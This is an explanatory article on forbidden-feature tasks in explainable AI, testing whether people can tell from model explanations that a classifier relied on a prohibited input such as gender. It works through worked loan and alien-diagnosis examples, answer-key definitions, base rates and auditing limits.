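# Forbidden-feature tasks: testing whether people can use explanations to see that a model relied on an input it should not use

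## What the task asks and what a reader needs to know first

A forbidden-feature task tests whether people can use an explanation of a machine-learning model to detect when the model relies on information it should not use. The participant sees one of the model's decisions with an explanation of it, and says whether the forbidden information played a part. These tests are part of explainable AI, the field of research that tries to make how models work understandable to people. The field has produced many explanation methods, but much less evidence about which of them help people do a job.

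*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the task its name and motivates it with a compliance problem. A model recommends whether to grant a loan, and an employee must decide whether the model relied on an attribute that the law rules out, such as gender. The employee would not need an explanation if they could rerun the model with gender removed, but in this task they have only the application, the recommendation and whatever the explanation software provides.

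### A loan decision in numbers

A model, for present purposes, is a function: it takes a list of inputs and returns an output. Each input is a feature. Suppose a lender's model has three of them: income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and whether the applicant is a woman (1 for yes, 0 for no). It computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1 × woman

and recommends the loan if the score is at least 1. A woman with an income of $50,000 and debts of $30,000 scores 10 − 9 − 1 = 0, so the model recommends refusal. A man with the same finances scores 1 and gets the loan.

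An explanation is anything that helps a person understand why the model produced that output, such as a set of if-then rules, a few similar past cases or a paragraph of prose. Most forbidden-feature tests use feature attribution, which gives each input a number whose size shows how strongly it influenced the decision and whose sign shows in which direction. For a model this simple, the natural attribution is the list of weights: income 2, debt −3, woman −1. An employee who sees the −1 has good reason to answer yes.

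Most models in use are too complicated for anyone to read the weights off like this, so software has to estimate the attribution, and the estimate can mislead. Suppose the software keeps only the two largest numbers to make the explanation easier to read. Researchers call an explanation with few non-zero numbers sparse. The software now reports income 2, debt −3, woman 0. The employee reads this correctly but wrongly concludes that the model did not use the "woman" input. A faithful explanation matches what the model computes, and this one is no longer faithful about the input the employee is checking.

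If the same woman had an income of $80,000, she would score 6 and get the loan. An otherwise identical man would score 7 and get it too. The model would deduct a point for her gender but recommend the loan either way, so whether it "used" gender depends on what the word means. Whoever builds the test has to define "used", because the definition determines the answer key, which is the correct yes or no for each case, computed from the model itself.

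The participant never sees the answer key during the test proper. For each case the screen shows:

- which feature is forbidden
- the values of all the inputs
- the model's decision
- the explanation

The yes-or-no question is below that. Nofshin and colleagues kept this layout when they tested the task on people, but replaced the loan scenario with one about a doctor diagnosing aliens.

### Forbidden features and spurious features

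A feature is forbidden when a law, a rule or the test's designer prohibits its use, whether or not it helps predict the outcome. For example, gender might predict repayment well in some lender's records, but the law could still prohibit the lender from using it.

A spurious feature is a problem for a different reason. It predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The standard example is a hospital tag on an X-ray. If one hospital sends in most of the sick patients, a model can score well by picking up the tag and ignoring the lungs. The model's accuracy falls at a hospital with different tags, so ordinary testing on new data has a fair chance of exposing the problem. Relying on a forbidden feature that truly predicts the outcome may not lower accuracy anywhere, so someone has to look for it deliberately.

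Test designers sometimes choose the forbidden features by asking people. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed 47 law students the 37 features in a dataset of American bail decisions and asked which ones a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list of features to leave out by a wide margin, while past jail terms and past failures to appear in court topped the list of features to use. The survey does not establish what the law requires, but it gives a test a defensible starting point.

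Deleting the forbidden column from the data may not be enough, because other columns can carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani give the example of zip codes, from which a model can partly reconstruct race. A permitted input of this sort is called a proxy feature. On a strict reading, a model that relies on zip code but never receives race has not used the forbidden feature, so the correct answer in the test is "no", regardless of how a court might judge the lender.

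### One decision or the whole model

The compliance case is a per-decision task, in which the employee judges one recommendation at a time. In a whole-model task, the person judges whether the model relies on the feature at all, or whether it is fit to deploy. The correct answers to the two tasks can differ. For example, a model might use gender only for applicants near the borderline, in which case it does rely on gender, but not in most individual decisions.

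Nofshin and colleagues study only per-decision tasks, partly because many real jobs have that form and partly because the simpler structure suited their method of simulating users. The bail study is a whole-model task, and its results show how much people's judgments depend on whether what they read mentions the forbidden feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model from readable if-then rules that used race and gender. They then showed 41 of their law students either the rules or one of three explanations of them, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the rules, 9.1% said yes. Of those who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender, 10% did. Of those who saw an explanation that replaced both with past jail terms and missed court dates, 88% did.

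Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are coarse, but a gap of that size is hard to attribute to chance. The students seem to have done the task competently with the material they had, looking for the forbidden features and distrusting the model when they found them.

Scoring works differently in the two kinds of task. The correct answer to "would you deploy this?" can't be computed from the model, so Lakkaraju and Bastani needed the group that saw the real rules, whose distrust served as the standard for everyone else. In a per-decision task, the correct answers come from the model, and each participant answers many questions. Some per-decision studies ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) had people use the explanation to rate how much a hate-speech classifier's prediction appeared to rest on racial bias or stereotypes.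 Their ratings did not closely match the paper's automatic measure of the same explanations, which is a reason to be careful about replacing human judges with a formula.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Much of the evidence about explanations comes from two other tasks, which *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed as tests of understanding.

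In forward simulation, the person predicts the model's output. Given the three weights and the woman with $50,000 of income and $30,000 of debt, for instance, they predict whether the model will recommend the loan. Some explanations nearly give away the answer. For example, LIME, a widely used attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input, also displays a predicted output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided this problem by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another.

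In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the output and predicts how it would change if the input changed. For example, the lender refused her at $50,000, and the person predicts the decision at $60,000. The correct answer is that she scores 2 and gets the loan. In the original proposal, people would edit the input themselves until the output flipped. Hase and Bansal made the edits for them and asked only for the prediction, because that is easier to run with many cases. Researchers now apply the same test to language models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses the model's new answer, once without an explanation and once with it. The difference in accuracy measures what the explanation contributed.

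In both simulation tasks, the person has to combine several numbers. In the forbidden-feature task, at least as Nofshin and colleagues first described it, the person only has to check whether the number beside the forbidden feature is zero. So an explanation can be good for one task and bad for another. The trimmed loan explanation, which dropped the −1, is an example. People who use it for forward simulation will be wrong only about women whose finances alone would score at least 1 but less than 2, but people who use it to check for gender will never see that the model relied on it.

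The tasks overlap when a counterfactual question changes the forbidden feature itself. Someone asked whether the lender would have approved this applicant as a man is answering nearly the same question as the compliance employee.

### From early demonstrations to a named task

The hope that explanations would expose bad cues started with individual cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017), describes one from a 1990s project to predict which patients would die. The project found a rule that people with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia. Doctors considered those patients high-risk and treated them aggressively, which brought their death rate down. A hospital that took the rule at face value might have withheld that treatment. People could object to the rule because they could read it. The asthma case doesn't fit either definition above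 well, because nobody had forbidden asthma as an input and it has a medical connection to pneumonia. The problem was the direction of the effect. The best-known later demonstration, about a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, is a clearer example of a spurious feature.

Researchers then measured whether explanations helped people in general, and the results were much less encouraging. Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 responses from 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, testing five explanation methods on movie reviews and income records. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, from a baseline of roughly 71%. One other method, which compares an input with typical examples, helped with counterfactual simulation. Nothing else produced a clear improvement, although with so few participants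 the study could easily have missed modest ones. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them, which is a large part of the case for using tasks with an answer key rather than asking participants whether they found an explanation useful.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and also found uneven results. Fifteen of the studies dealt with undesired behavior detection, which includes spotting when a model uses features it should not. In studies that measured whether people noticed biased features, detection rates were around half or somewhat better. In one study of discriminatory decisions, people were 88.9% accurate. Studies of whether people saw a system as fair reached no consensus. Averaging these figures would mean little because they come from different tasks with different chances of guessing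 right.

Nofshin and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 31 May 2024 and a revision on 18 September. The May version describes the forbidden-feature task and forward simulation as two tasks already popular in the literature. Nofshin and colleagues gave the forbidden-feature task a name and a formal statement, and tried to work out which properties an explanation needs for each task before paying for a study with people. The September revision added counterfactual simulation as a third task.

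These doubts persist. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Their 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw little besides the candidate's profile and the prediction. The other groups also saw accuracy figures, and one of them was also shown charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar past candidates. The extra material was all correct, but it didn't show which inputs the model used.

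In the group given the least information, 12 of 28 people remarked on a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more. Across the study, three people partly identified what drove the predictions and nobody identified it fully. Correll and colleagues deliberately withheld feature attributions, which would have revealed the answer, so the result is not evidence that attributions fail. It does suggest that adding accurate but irrelevant detail can make people worse at noticing a forbidden feature, and tests that compare long explanations with short ones need to account for this.

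### The steps of a test

Running a forbidden-feature test with people takes roughly four steps:

1. Build a model, decide what counts as using the feature, and compute the answer key.
2. Choose cases for which the correct answer varies, so that nobody can score well by always saying yes or by guessing from the inputs.
3. Prepare the explanations and try the study on simulated users, which are small programs that learn to do the participant's task.
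4. Recruit people, give them practice, run the test and score the answers.

In harder versions of the task, the designer may not tell participants which feature to look for, the explanation may be wrong about that feature, or the model may be a language model that explains its answers in text. A team that finds that a model relies on a forbidden feature still has to stop it from doing so.

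## Building the model and deciding what counts as using the feature

To mark people's answers, researchers need to know whether the model relies on the forbidden feature, such as gender. The safest way to know is to write the model by hand, because whoever picks its numbers knows how it uses each feature. Most machine-learning models are instead trained by software that adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and it can take real work afterwards to find out whether such a model relies on gender.

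Designers who invent the training data still can't be sure which features the model uses. If they make up loan records in which only income and debt determine repayment, a model trained on those records may still use gender, because quite different models can fit the same data about equally well (statisticians call this the Rashomon effect). For this reason, *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a set of small tests for attribution methods, pairs invented data with hand-built neural networks. Building the networks by hand also makes it possible to tell whether the attribution method is at fault when it gives a strange answer. With a trained model, the fault could lie in either the method or the model.

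In a hand-written model, an input can also have exactly zero effect. In a trained network, almost every input shifts the output at least slightly, so Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) had to set a threshold to build their answer key in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and counted the network as sensitive to that feature only if the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. This threshold is reasonable, but a different one would have produced a different answer key.

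The drawback of writing the model by hand is that the designer can build in the result. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their model many small non-zero weights to test whether complete explanations beat sparse ones, which leave small weights out. Such an experiment can show that complete explanations work better under favourable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in real lending or medicine. Some researchers instead train a model on data with a planted signal, which is more realistic but makes it less certain whether the model uses the forbidden feature.

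### A model with four regions

The model behind the alien-doctor study is a function called f_wiggle. (The first version of the paper calls it f_piece, and the revision adds it to two others, f_sparse and f_trend+wiggle, written for other tasks.) It takes an alien's measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and returns a diagnosis of 1 or 0. It works in two steps:

1. Look at the alien's core temperature and choose one of four sets of weights.
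2. Multiply each measurement by its weight and add up the results. If the total, called the score here, is above zero, return 1. Otherwise return 0.

These are the weights:

| Column | Trait | Region 1: temperature up to 0.25 | Region 2: above 0.25, up to 0.5 | Region 3: above 0.5, up to 0.75 | Region 4: above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core temperature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Pulse rate | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.05 |
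| 3 | Antenna length | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | Glow (forbidden) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 5 | Hearing score | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | Skin moisture | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 7 | Eye reflex | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | Limb flexibility | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 9 | Tentacle reflex | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | Brainwave activity | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 11 | Neural sync | −0.7 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

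The numbers are from the paper, which prints them as a matrix with one row per region. The trait names are inferred from a screenshot of the test that Nofshin and colleagues published. It shows eleven named traits with an attribution for each, and the attributions are exactly four times the region 1 weights if the traits go in the order above. Core temperature and glow both have an attribution of zero, so the attributions don't show which of them is column 1. The alien in the screenshot has a core temperature of 0.1 and a glow of 0.8, and if glow were column 1, the model would have applied the region 4 weights. Glow is therefore almost certainly column 4, with weights of 0, 0.2, 0 and −0.8.

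The text describes ten inputs, but the matrix has eleven columns. In the paper's worked example, the ten listed inputs contribute −0.11 and the published score is 0.89. The sums only work if there is an eleventh input that equals 1, so column 11 is a constant that the model adds to every score in a region. The screenshot fits this, since it shows neural sync at 100 out of 100. Participants apparently saw the constant as one more trait.

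The model weighs every feature except glow the same way in regions 2 and 3. It counts glow for an alien with a core temperature of 0.5 but not for one at 0.51. This lets the test designer show two almost identical cases with different correct answers.

### The answer key and its misprint

For an input x and a forbidden feature d, Nofshin and colleagues define the correct answer as

y* = 1{f(x) = f(x without d)}

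The notation 1{…} means 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. According to the surrounding text, an answer of 1 means that the model used the forbidden feature. The formula as printed, in both versions of the paper, gives the opposite. If removing glow leaves the diagnosis unchanged, the statement in braces is true and the key reads "used". The sign should be ≠:

y* = 1{f(x) ≠ f(x without d)}

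This is probably a misprint, because the practice cases in the paper's appendix have the answers the right way round. But anyone who copies the printed formula into code will give a perfect participant a score of zero.

The practice cases can include a pair that is identical except that glow has an attribution of zero in one case and not in the other. The correct answers are "not used" and "used". This teaches people that any non-zero weight counts as use, but the formula requires glow to change the diagnosis. A model can easily give glow some weight without glow changing the diagnosis.

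### Three rules for "used"

There are at least three defensible rules for when a model has used a feature in a decision:

- The weight rule: the feature has a non-zero weight among the weights that apply to this case.
- The score rule: removing the feature changes the score.
- The output rule: removing the feature changes the final decision.

Take an alien with these measurements, in the order of the table:

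(0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 1)

Its core temperature is 0.3, so the region 2 weights apply. Multiplying and adding gives

0 − 0.48 − 0.06 + 0.16 + 0.01 − 0.45 − 0.02 − 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.06 + 1 = 0.09

The score is above zero, so the model returns 1. Glow adds 0.16 to the score. Without it, the score would be −0.07 and the model would return 0. Under all three rules, the model used glow in this case.

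If the pulse rate drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the score rises to 0.41. Without glow it would be 0.25. The weight on glow is still 0.2 and glow still contributes 0.16, but the model returns 1 with or without glow. The model therefore uses glow under the weight rule and the score rule, but not under the output rule. The table adds two more variations on the first alien. Removing glow means setting it to zero each time.

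| Change to the first alien | Score | Score without glow | Weight rule | Score rule | Output rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | −0.07 | yes | yes | yes |
| Pulse rate 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.25 | yes | yes | no |
| Glow 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 | yes | no | no |
| Core temperature 0.6 | −0.07 | −0.07 | no | no | no |

Suppose a participant sees the correct weights and checks whether the number beside glow is zero. They will get all four answers right under the weight rule but only two under the output rule, even though they read the explanation correctly. If the designer teaches the weight rule in practice but marks answers by the output rule, the test will understate how well people read explanations.

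The choice also affects how often the correct answer is "yes". If an alien's traits were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the weight rule would give "yes" for half of the aliens, those in regions 2 and 4. The output rule, again with glow set to zero, would give "yes" for about one in ten.

The weight rule can miss a feature that the model uses. In f_wiggle, core temperature has a weight of zero in every region, but it decides which weights apply. If the first alien's core temperature fell from 0.3 to 0, the region 1 weights would apply, the score would drop to −0.37 and the diagnosis would change. If the designer had forbidden core temperature instead of glow, the weight rule would have wrongly given "not used" every time.

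The opposite error is also possible. A programmer could add "+ woman − woman" to the loan formula from the previous section, and gender would then appear in the calculation without affecting the result. Lee and colleagues built a less artificial example. Their network computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Some inputs have non-zero weights but add the same amount to every class's score, so their contributions cancel out in the conversion and don't change the probabilities. A designer who adopts the score rule therefore has to specify whether "score" means the class scores or the probabilities.

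*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) avoids both errors by defining sensitivity through outputs alone. It counts a model as sensitive to a feature if at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature gets different outputs. The paper also shows that in a linear classifier, which applies one set of weights to everybody and returns yes or no, such a pair exists if and only if the feature's weight is non-zero. For these models, the weight rule therefore tests whether the feature could change anyone's decision, while the output rule tests whether it could change the decision for the person at hand.

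### Which rule fits which question

Some American laws seem to fit one rule better than another. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor may not "take a prohibited basis into account in any system" for evaluating creditworthiness, apart from listed exceptions. This is closest to the weight rule. The woman with an income of $80,000 in the previous section got her loan, but the lender deducted a point for her gender, which on a natural reading means it took gender into account.

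The output rule closely matches the but-for test in employment law. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this traditional test to interpret what it means for an employer to act "because of" sex. Under the test, a judge should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* notes that a few months earlier, in *Comcast*, the Court also required a plaintiff suing over race discrimination in contracts to show but-for causation. By this test, gender caused the refusal of the woman with an income of $50,000, because a man with the same finances would have got the loan. Her gender made no difference to the outcome for the woman with an income of $80,000.

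The Court also noted that an event often has several but-for causes. The refused woman would also have got the loan with an income of $55,000, so her income was a but-for cause too. That doesn't excuse the lender, and participants in a test may need to be told this, since some will want to name the one real reason.

The output rule can also miss forbidden features that the model used. Suppose a model refuses anyone who is a woman or is over 60, and a 65-year-old woman applies. If the reviewer changes only her gender, the model still refuses her because of her age, and if the reviewer changes only her age, it still refuses her because of her gender. Under the output rule, the model used neither feature, even though they were its only reasons for refusing her. A designer with more than one forbidden feature should either test them together or avoid the output rule.

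Outside the law, the right rule depends on how the answer will be used. A developer cleaning up a model before release should care about any dependence on the feature, so the weight rule or the pairs that Yadav and colleagues use would suit that purpose. If the score itself has consequences, such as setting the interest rate, the score rule is the natural choice, and the woman with $80,000 does have a complaint. For an appeal against a single refusal, the output rule seems right.

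### What "without the feature" means

The score rule and the output rule both require removing a feature, but a model usually can't run with an input missing, so another value has to replace it. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) lists the three standard options: a fixed value (usually zero or the feature's average), a random draw from all the values the feature takes, or a random draw from the values it takes in cases where the other features are similar.

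These three calculations give different answers for the first alien, even though the model and the alien stay the same. Setting glow to zero gives a score of −0.07, and the diagnosis changes. If glow is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.03, and the diagnosis stays the same. With random draws, the diagnosis changes whenever the new value is 0.35 or less, which happens 35% of the time. The designer has to decide whether 35% is enough to count as use.

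Zero is the simplest choice and suits f_wiggle fairly well, because it deletes glow's term from the sum. It works less well when zero is an informative value. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate, where zero means that the heart has stopped. Zero can also mean something the designer didn't intend. Bilodeau and colleagues followed the common practice of shifting each feature so that its average was zero before training their networks on tabular data. After that shift, setting a feature to zero sets it to its average.

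Setting an input to zero can also make the key depend on how the input was coded. In the loan formula, setting gender to zero turns the refused woman into a man and she gets the loan, so the key lists gender as "used". Suppose the lender's programmer had instead coded men as 1 and women as 0, and adjusted the formula to keep everyone's score the same. Her gender would already be zero, so setting it to zero would change nothing, and the key would list gender as "not used" for the same applicant, the same decision and in effect the same model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses the coding of gender to make this point about attributions, and notes that an average baseline removes the problem.

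Using the average value can also be a problem. If half the applicants are women, the average gender is 0.5, which gives the refused woman a score of 0.5. She needs a score of 1, so the output rule gives "not used". But nobody has a gender of 0.5, and the comparison that matters is with a man. For a feature with only a few possible values, it seems better to try each of the other values in turn than to use the standard options.

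Drawing the replacement from similar cases keeps the altered record realistic. Random draws from the whole dataset can produce combinations that never occur, and a trained model's behavior on those is unpredictable. But suppose 95% of the applicants who resemble the refused woman are also women. Sampling from them would draw a man only 5% of the time, so the decision would change in 5% of draws, compared with half if the draws came from all applicants. The key can therefore miss the model's use of gender when other features act as proxies for it. Drawing from similar cases also requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. This is harder to get right, which is one reason researchers more often use fixed values or draws from the whole dataset.

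The explanation depends on the same choice, so the designer should make it once and apply it to both the explanation and the answer key. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main attribution methods and concludes that none is free of such assumptions. For example, an alien in region 2 might have a glow of exactly 0.5. Some attribution methods measure a feature's contribution relative to its average. For a linear score, this is weight × (value − average), which here is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If the answer key applies the score rule with glow set to zero, the score changes by 0.1 and the correct answer is "used". The explanation and the key are both correct by their own definitions, but a participant who trusts the explanation gets the question wrong.

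Nofshin and colleagues mostly avoid this by using the model's own weights as the faithful explanation, which requires no replacement value for a missing feature. Someone running the same test with off-the-shelf attribution software would have to look up which value it uses.

### Why not change the input and see?

Anyone who can compute the answer key has already found out whether the model used the feature, by changing the input and looking at the output, so it is unclear why they would want an explanation.

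Bilodeau and colleagues give this objection mathematical support. They study attribution methods that are "complete", meaning that the attributions add up to the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output over some set of reference cases. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, are complete. Completeness makes each attribution depend partly on what the model does with cases far from the one in question. They prove that when models are flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, two of them can have the same attribution for a feature even though only one responds to small changes in it, so someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than guessing which kind of model they have.

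They then tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and methods based on the model's gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

Direct testing, by contrast, comes with a guarantee. The tester tries random values of the feature and reports a dependence if any of them changes the output by more than a set amount. This never raises a false alarm, and it misses fewer real dependences the more values the tester tries. In one example, the tester wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in ten features (say, ten pixels of a watermark) can move the output by more than 1%, for models whose output can't change faster than their inputs. Catching over 90% of such dependences takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model. By the same formula, a single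 feature would take about five runs. If the feature is gender, recorded as one of two values, one extra run shows whether changing it affects the output for a given applicant.

The objection is therefore correct for a person who has the model, knows which feature is forbidden and can run the model again. That person should change the input. The argument for the forbidden-feature task depends on people who don't meet all three conditions.

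Many reviewers, like the compliance employee in the previous section, can't run the model. Outside auditors often have more access, but the company sets the terms. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes that the model's owner prepare a pool of test cases for the auditor to choose from, so that the auditor can't collect enough outputs to copy the model. If the pool contains no two applicants who differ only in gender, the auditor can't run the direct test.

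This seems to be the best reply, but it means that a reviewer who can't run the model can't check the explanation either. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) studies auditors who collect many decisions with their explanations and look for inconsistencies. They can need an impractically large number of queries, especially when the model has many inputs, and someone who receives a single decision and its explanation may have no way of knowing whether the explanation is made up. The employee therefore relies on someone with better access to have checked the explanation software. A test built on f_wiggle with its true weights assumes that this check has been done, and measures whether people can read an accurate explanation.

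Another reply is that direct tests often cover the whole model, while the reviewer has to judge one decision. Suppose an auditor tests random pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. To have a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of all such pairs get different outputs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs. The auditor may then know that gender sometimes matters, but not whether it mattered to the woman who is appealing. This is true, but it is an objection only to audits of the whole model. If anyone can rerun her application as a man's, that single run is a better test of whether gender mattered in her case than an attribution would be.

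If the company provides honest explanations, however, auditing the whole model can take far fewer queries. Yadav and colleagues consider explanations that show the nearest input with the opposite output. For a linear classifier, the difference between the two inputs is proportional to the weights, so a single explanation shows which features have zero weight. For the refused woman, the nearest successful application has about $1,430 more income, $2,140 less debt and a gender of 0.93 instead of 1. A gender of 0.93 is meaningless, but the change from 1 proves that the lender's model gives gender some weight. Other explanations help less. An "anchor", which describes a range of inputs that all get the same output, may in the worst case add nothing to what the outputs already show, although anchors considerably reduced the number of queries on standard datasets.

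The remaining defense of explanations is that people often don't know which feature to vary. A reviewer could try all 37 columns of the bail data from the previous section, but an X-ray has far too many pixels for that, and the number of runs needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features that might matter together. An explanation that highlights a hospital tag gives the reviewer a feature to test, and a few runs of the model can then confirm the suspicion. But a test that displays "glow is forbidden" at the top of the screen already identifies the feature for the participant, so a designer who wants to defend explanations on this ground has to leave it unnamed.

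## Choosing cases so that the answer varies

A good test needs cases with different answers as well as a correct answer key. If the answer to every case is "yes", a participant can get full marks by saying "yes" throughout, and nobody can learn anything about the explanations from the scores. Such a test is easy to create by accident. Nofshin and colleagues created one in both versions of their paper, with a different function each time. They noticed the problem and used neither function when they gave the forbidden-feature task to people.

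### Two functions that gave the answer away

The function in the May version is called f_box. It takes three inputs between 0 and 1, and the third decides which of the other two matters:

- If the third input is at most 0.25, or above 0.5 and up to 0.75, the function returns 1 when the second input is above 0.5.
- Otherwise, it returns 1 when the first input is above 0.5.

For the inputs (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), the third input is 0.3, so the first input determines the output. It is above 0.5, so the function returns 1.

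Simulated users scored 1.00 on f_box with every kind of explanation. On the four-region function that became f_wiggle, they scored 0.94 with the best kind and between 0.53 and 0.56 with the others. The May version attributes the perfect scores to the f_box cases having "only one label", because the model always used the forbidden feature, so those scores don't show that the explanations helped.

The May version doesn't name the forbidden input. It was probably the third, the only one the function reads every time. Even with that input forbidden, the answer is always "yes" only if reading an input counts as using it. Under the weight rule, the answer would always be "no", because the third input only selects which other input matters. Under the output rule, with the third input set to zero, the answer would be "yes" for about a quarter of evenly spread cases, so the test would have worked.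 The test would also have worked with the first input forbidden, since the function reads it about half the time.

The September revision renames the function f_sparse and no longer reports it as trivial. A different choice of forbidden input would explain this, but the paper doesn't mention one.

In the revision, the trivial case is f_trend+wiggle:

f(x) = sum over all inputs of (5 × sin(20 × input) + weight × input)

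The function returns a number, such as a risk score. Its printed weights are 20, −1, −20 and 1, although the text says there are five inputs. Each input contributes a steady trend with a wave on top. For example, an input of 0.5 with a weight of −1 contributes 5 × sin(10) − 0.5, or about −3.2. Removing an input changes the total except at a few exact values where the wave and the trend cancel. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that for this function "there is not a decision to make". They kept it for counterfactual simulation, where the correct answers vary.

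Any model that returns a number carries this risk under the output rule, unless the designer sets a minimum change that counts as use.

### How much an explanation can add

Let p be the base rate, the share of cases in which the model used the feature. A person who ignores the screen and always gives the more common answer answers a share max(p, 1 − p) of cases correctly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use the best constant answer as their baseline and define the value of information as how much an ideal reasoner could improve on it. A perfect explanation can raise the share of correct answers to 1, so it can add at most 1 − max(p, 1 − p).

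Information theory sets a similar limit. The uncertainty about the answer, before the person has seen the case, is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. An explanation can't remove more uncertainty than there is. For a test with 30 cases, the limits are:

| Base rate | Correct answers from "always yes" | Most that an explanation can add | Entropy in bits |
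|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 9 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes f_box and f_trend+wiggle. The third row describes a more common danger, because the test still appears to work. For instance, if a designer applied the output rule to randomly chosen aliens, "always no" would score about 90%, because glow rarely changes the diagnosis.

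Comparing people with "chance" doesn't fully solve this, because different ways of guessing give different scores. At a base rate of 0.9, someone who says "yes" at random nine times out of ten scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while someone who always says "yes" scores 0.9. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space*, a paper about reading decisions from brain activity, makes this point and uses balanced accuracy instead.

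*TRIAGE*, a review of ways to evaluate clinical AI models, defines balanced accuracy as the average of the accuracy in each class. If the classes are 27 "yes" cases and 3 "no" cases, a participant who always answers "yes" gets 27 out of 30 right, but their balanced accuracy is only (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Suppose another participant reads the explanations and gets 22 of the "yes" cases and all 3 "no" cases right. Their ordinary accuracy is lower, at 25 out of 30, but their balanced accuracy is 0.91.

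Balanced accuracy can make a lopsided test fairer, but each of the three "no" cases now moves the score by 17 percentage points, so one lucky guess matters a great deal. If every correct answer is "yes", balanced accuracy is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero.

### A trivial test can describe a serious violation

A feature that makes the test trivial can still be harmful. A lender that deducts a point from every woman's score may be breaking the law more seriously than one that does so only near the borderline, and the compliance employee should still report it. "Trivial" means only that the test can't distinguish an employee who understood the explanation from one who says "yes" to everything.

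In a whole-model task, a model that always uses the feature is a suitable case as long as the test also includes clean models, which don't rely on it. The base rate is then the share of models that rely on the feature, and the designer can set it to one half.

The bail study had no model that avoided the forbidden features, so a student who distrusts every model would have seemed to detect the problem. The group whose explanation left out race and gender partly makes up for this, because most of them were willing to deploy the model. The distrust in the other groups therefore can't have come from a habit of distrusting every model.

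In a small audit, Guo and colleagues trained one model on data that contained toxic comments and a clean model on data without them. They had a language model, Qwen3-14B, act as a human auditor and identify which kind of model it was examining. The explanation listed one to five of the internal features that mattered most to the audited model's output. Three features were enough to give an ideal reader nearly all the useful information, but even five raised the auditor's accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. Accuracy had a lot of room to rise, so the small gain suggests that the auditor read the explanations poorly.

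### Answers that people can get without the explanation

Even with a base rate of one half, people may be able to work out the answers from the rest of the screen without using the explanation. The loan formula, which deducts a point for women, has this problem under the score rule. Setting gender to zero changes the score of every woman and no man, so a participant only has to check whether the applicant is a woman.

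Under the weight rule, the answer for the same formula never varies, because the weight on gender is −1 for everybody. The same is true of every model that applies one set of weights to all cases. A per-decision task under the weight rule therefore needs either a model like f_wiggle, whose weights change from case to case, or more than one model.

Under the output rule, the answers vary, but participants can infer many of them from the decision alone. The formula only counts gender against women, so gender can't have changed the outcome for anyone who got the loan. A participant who notices this can correctly answer "no" for every approval.

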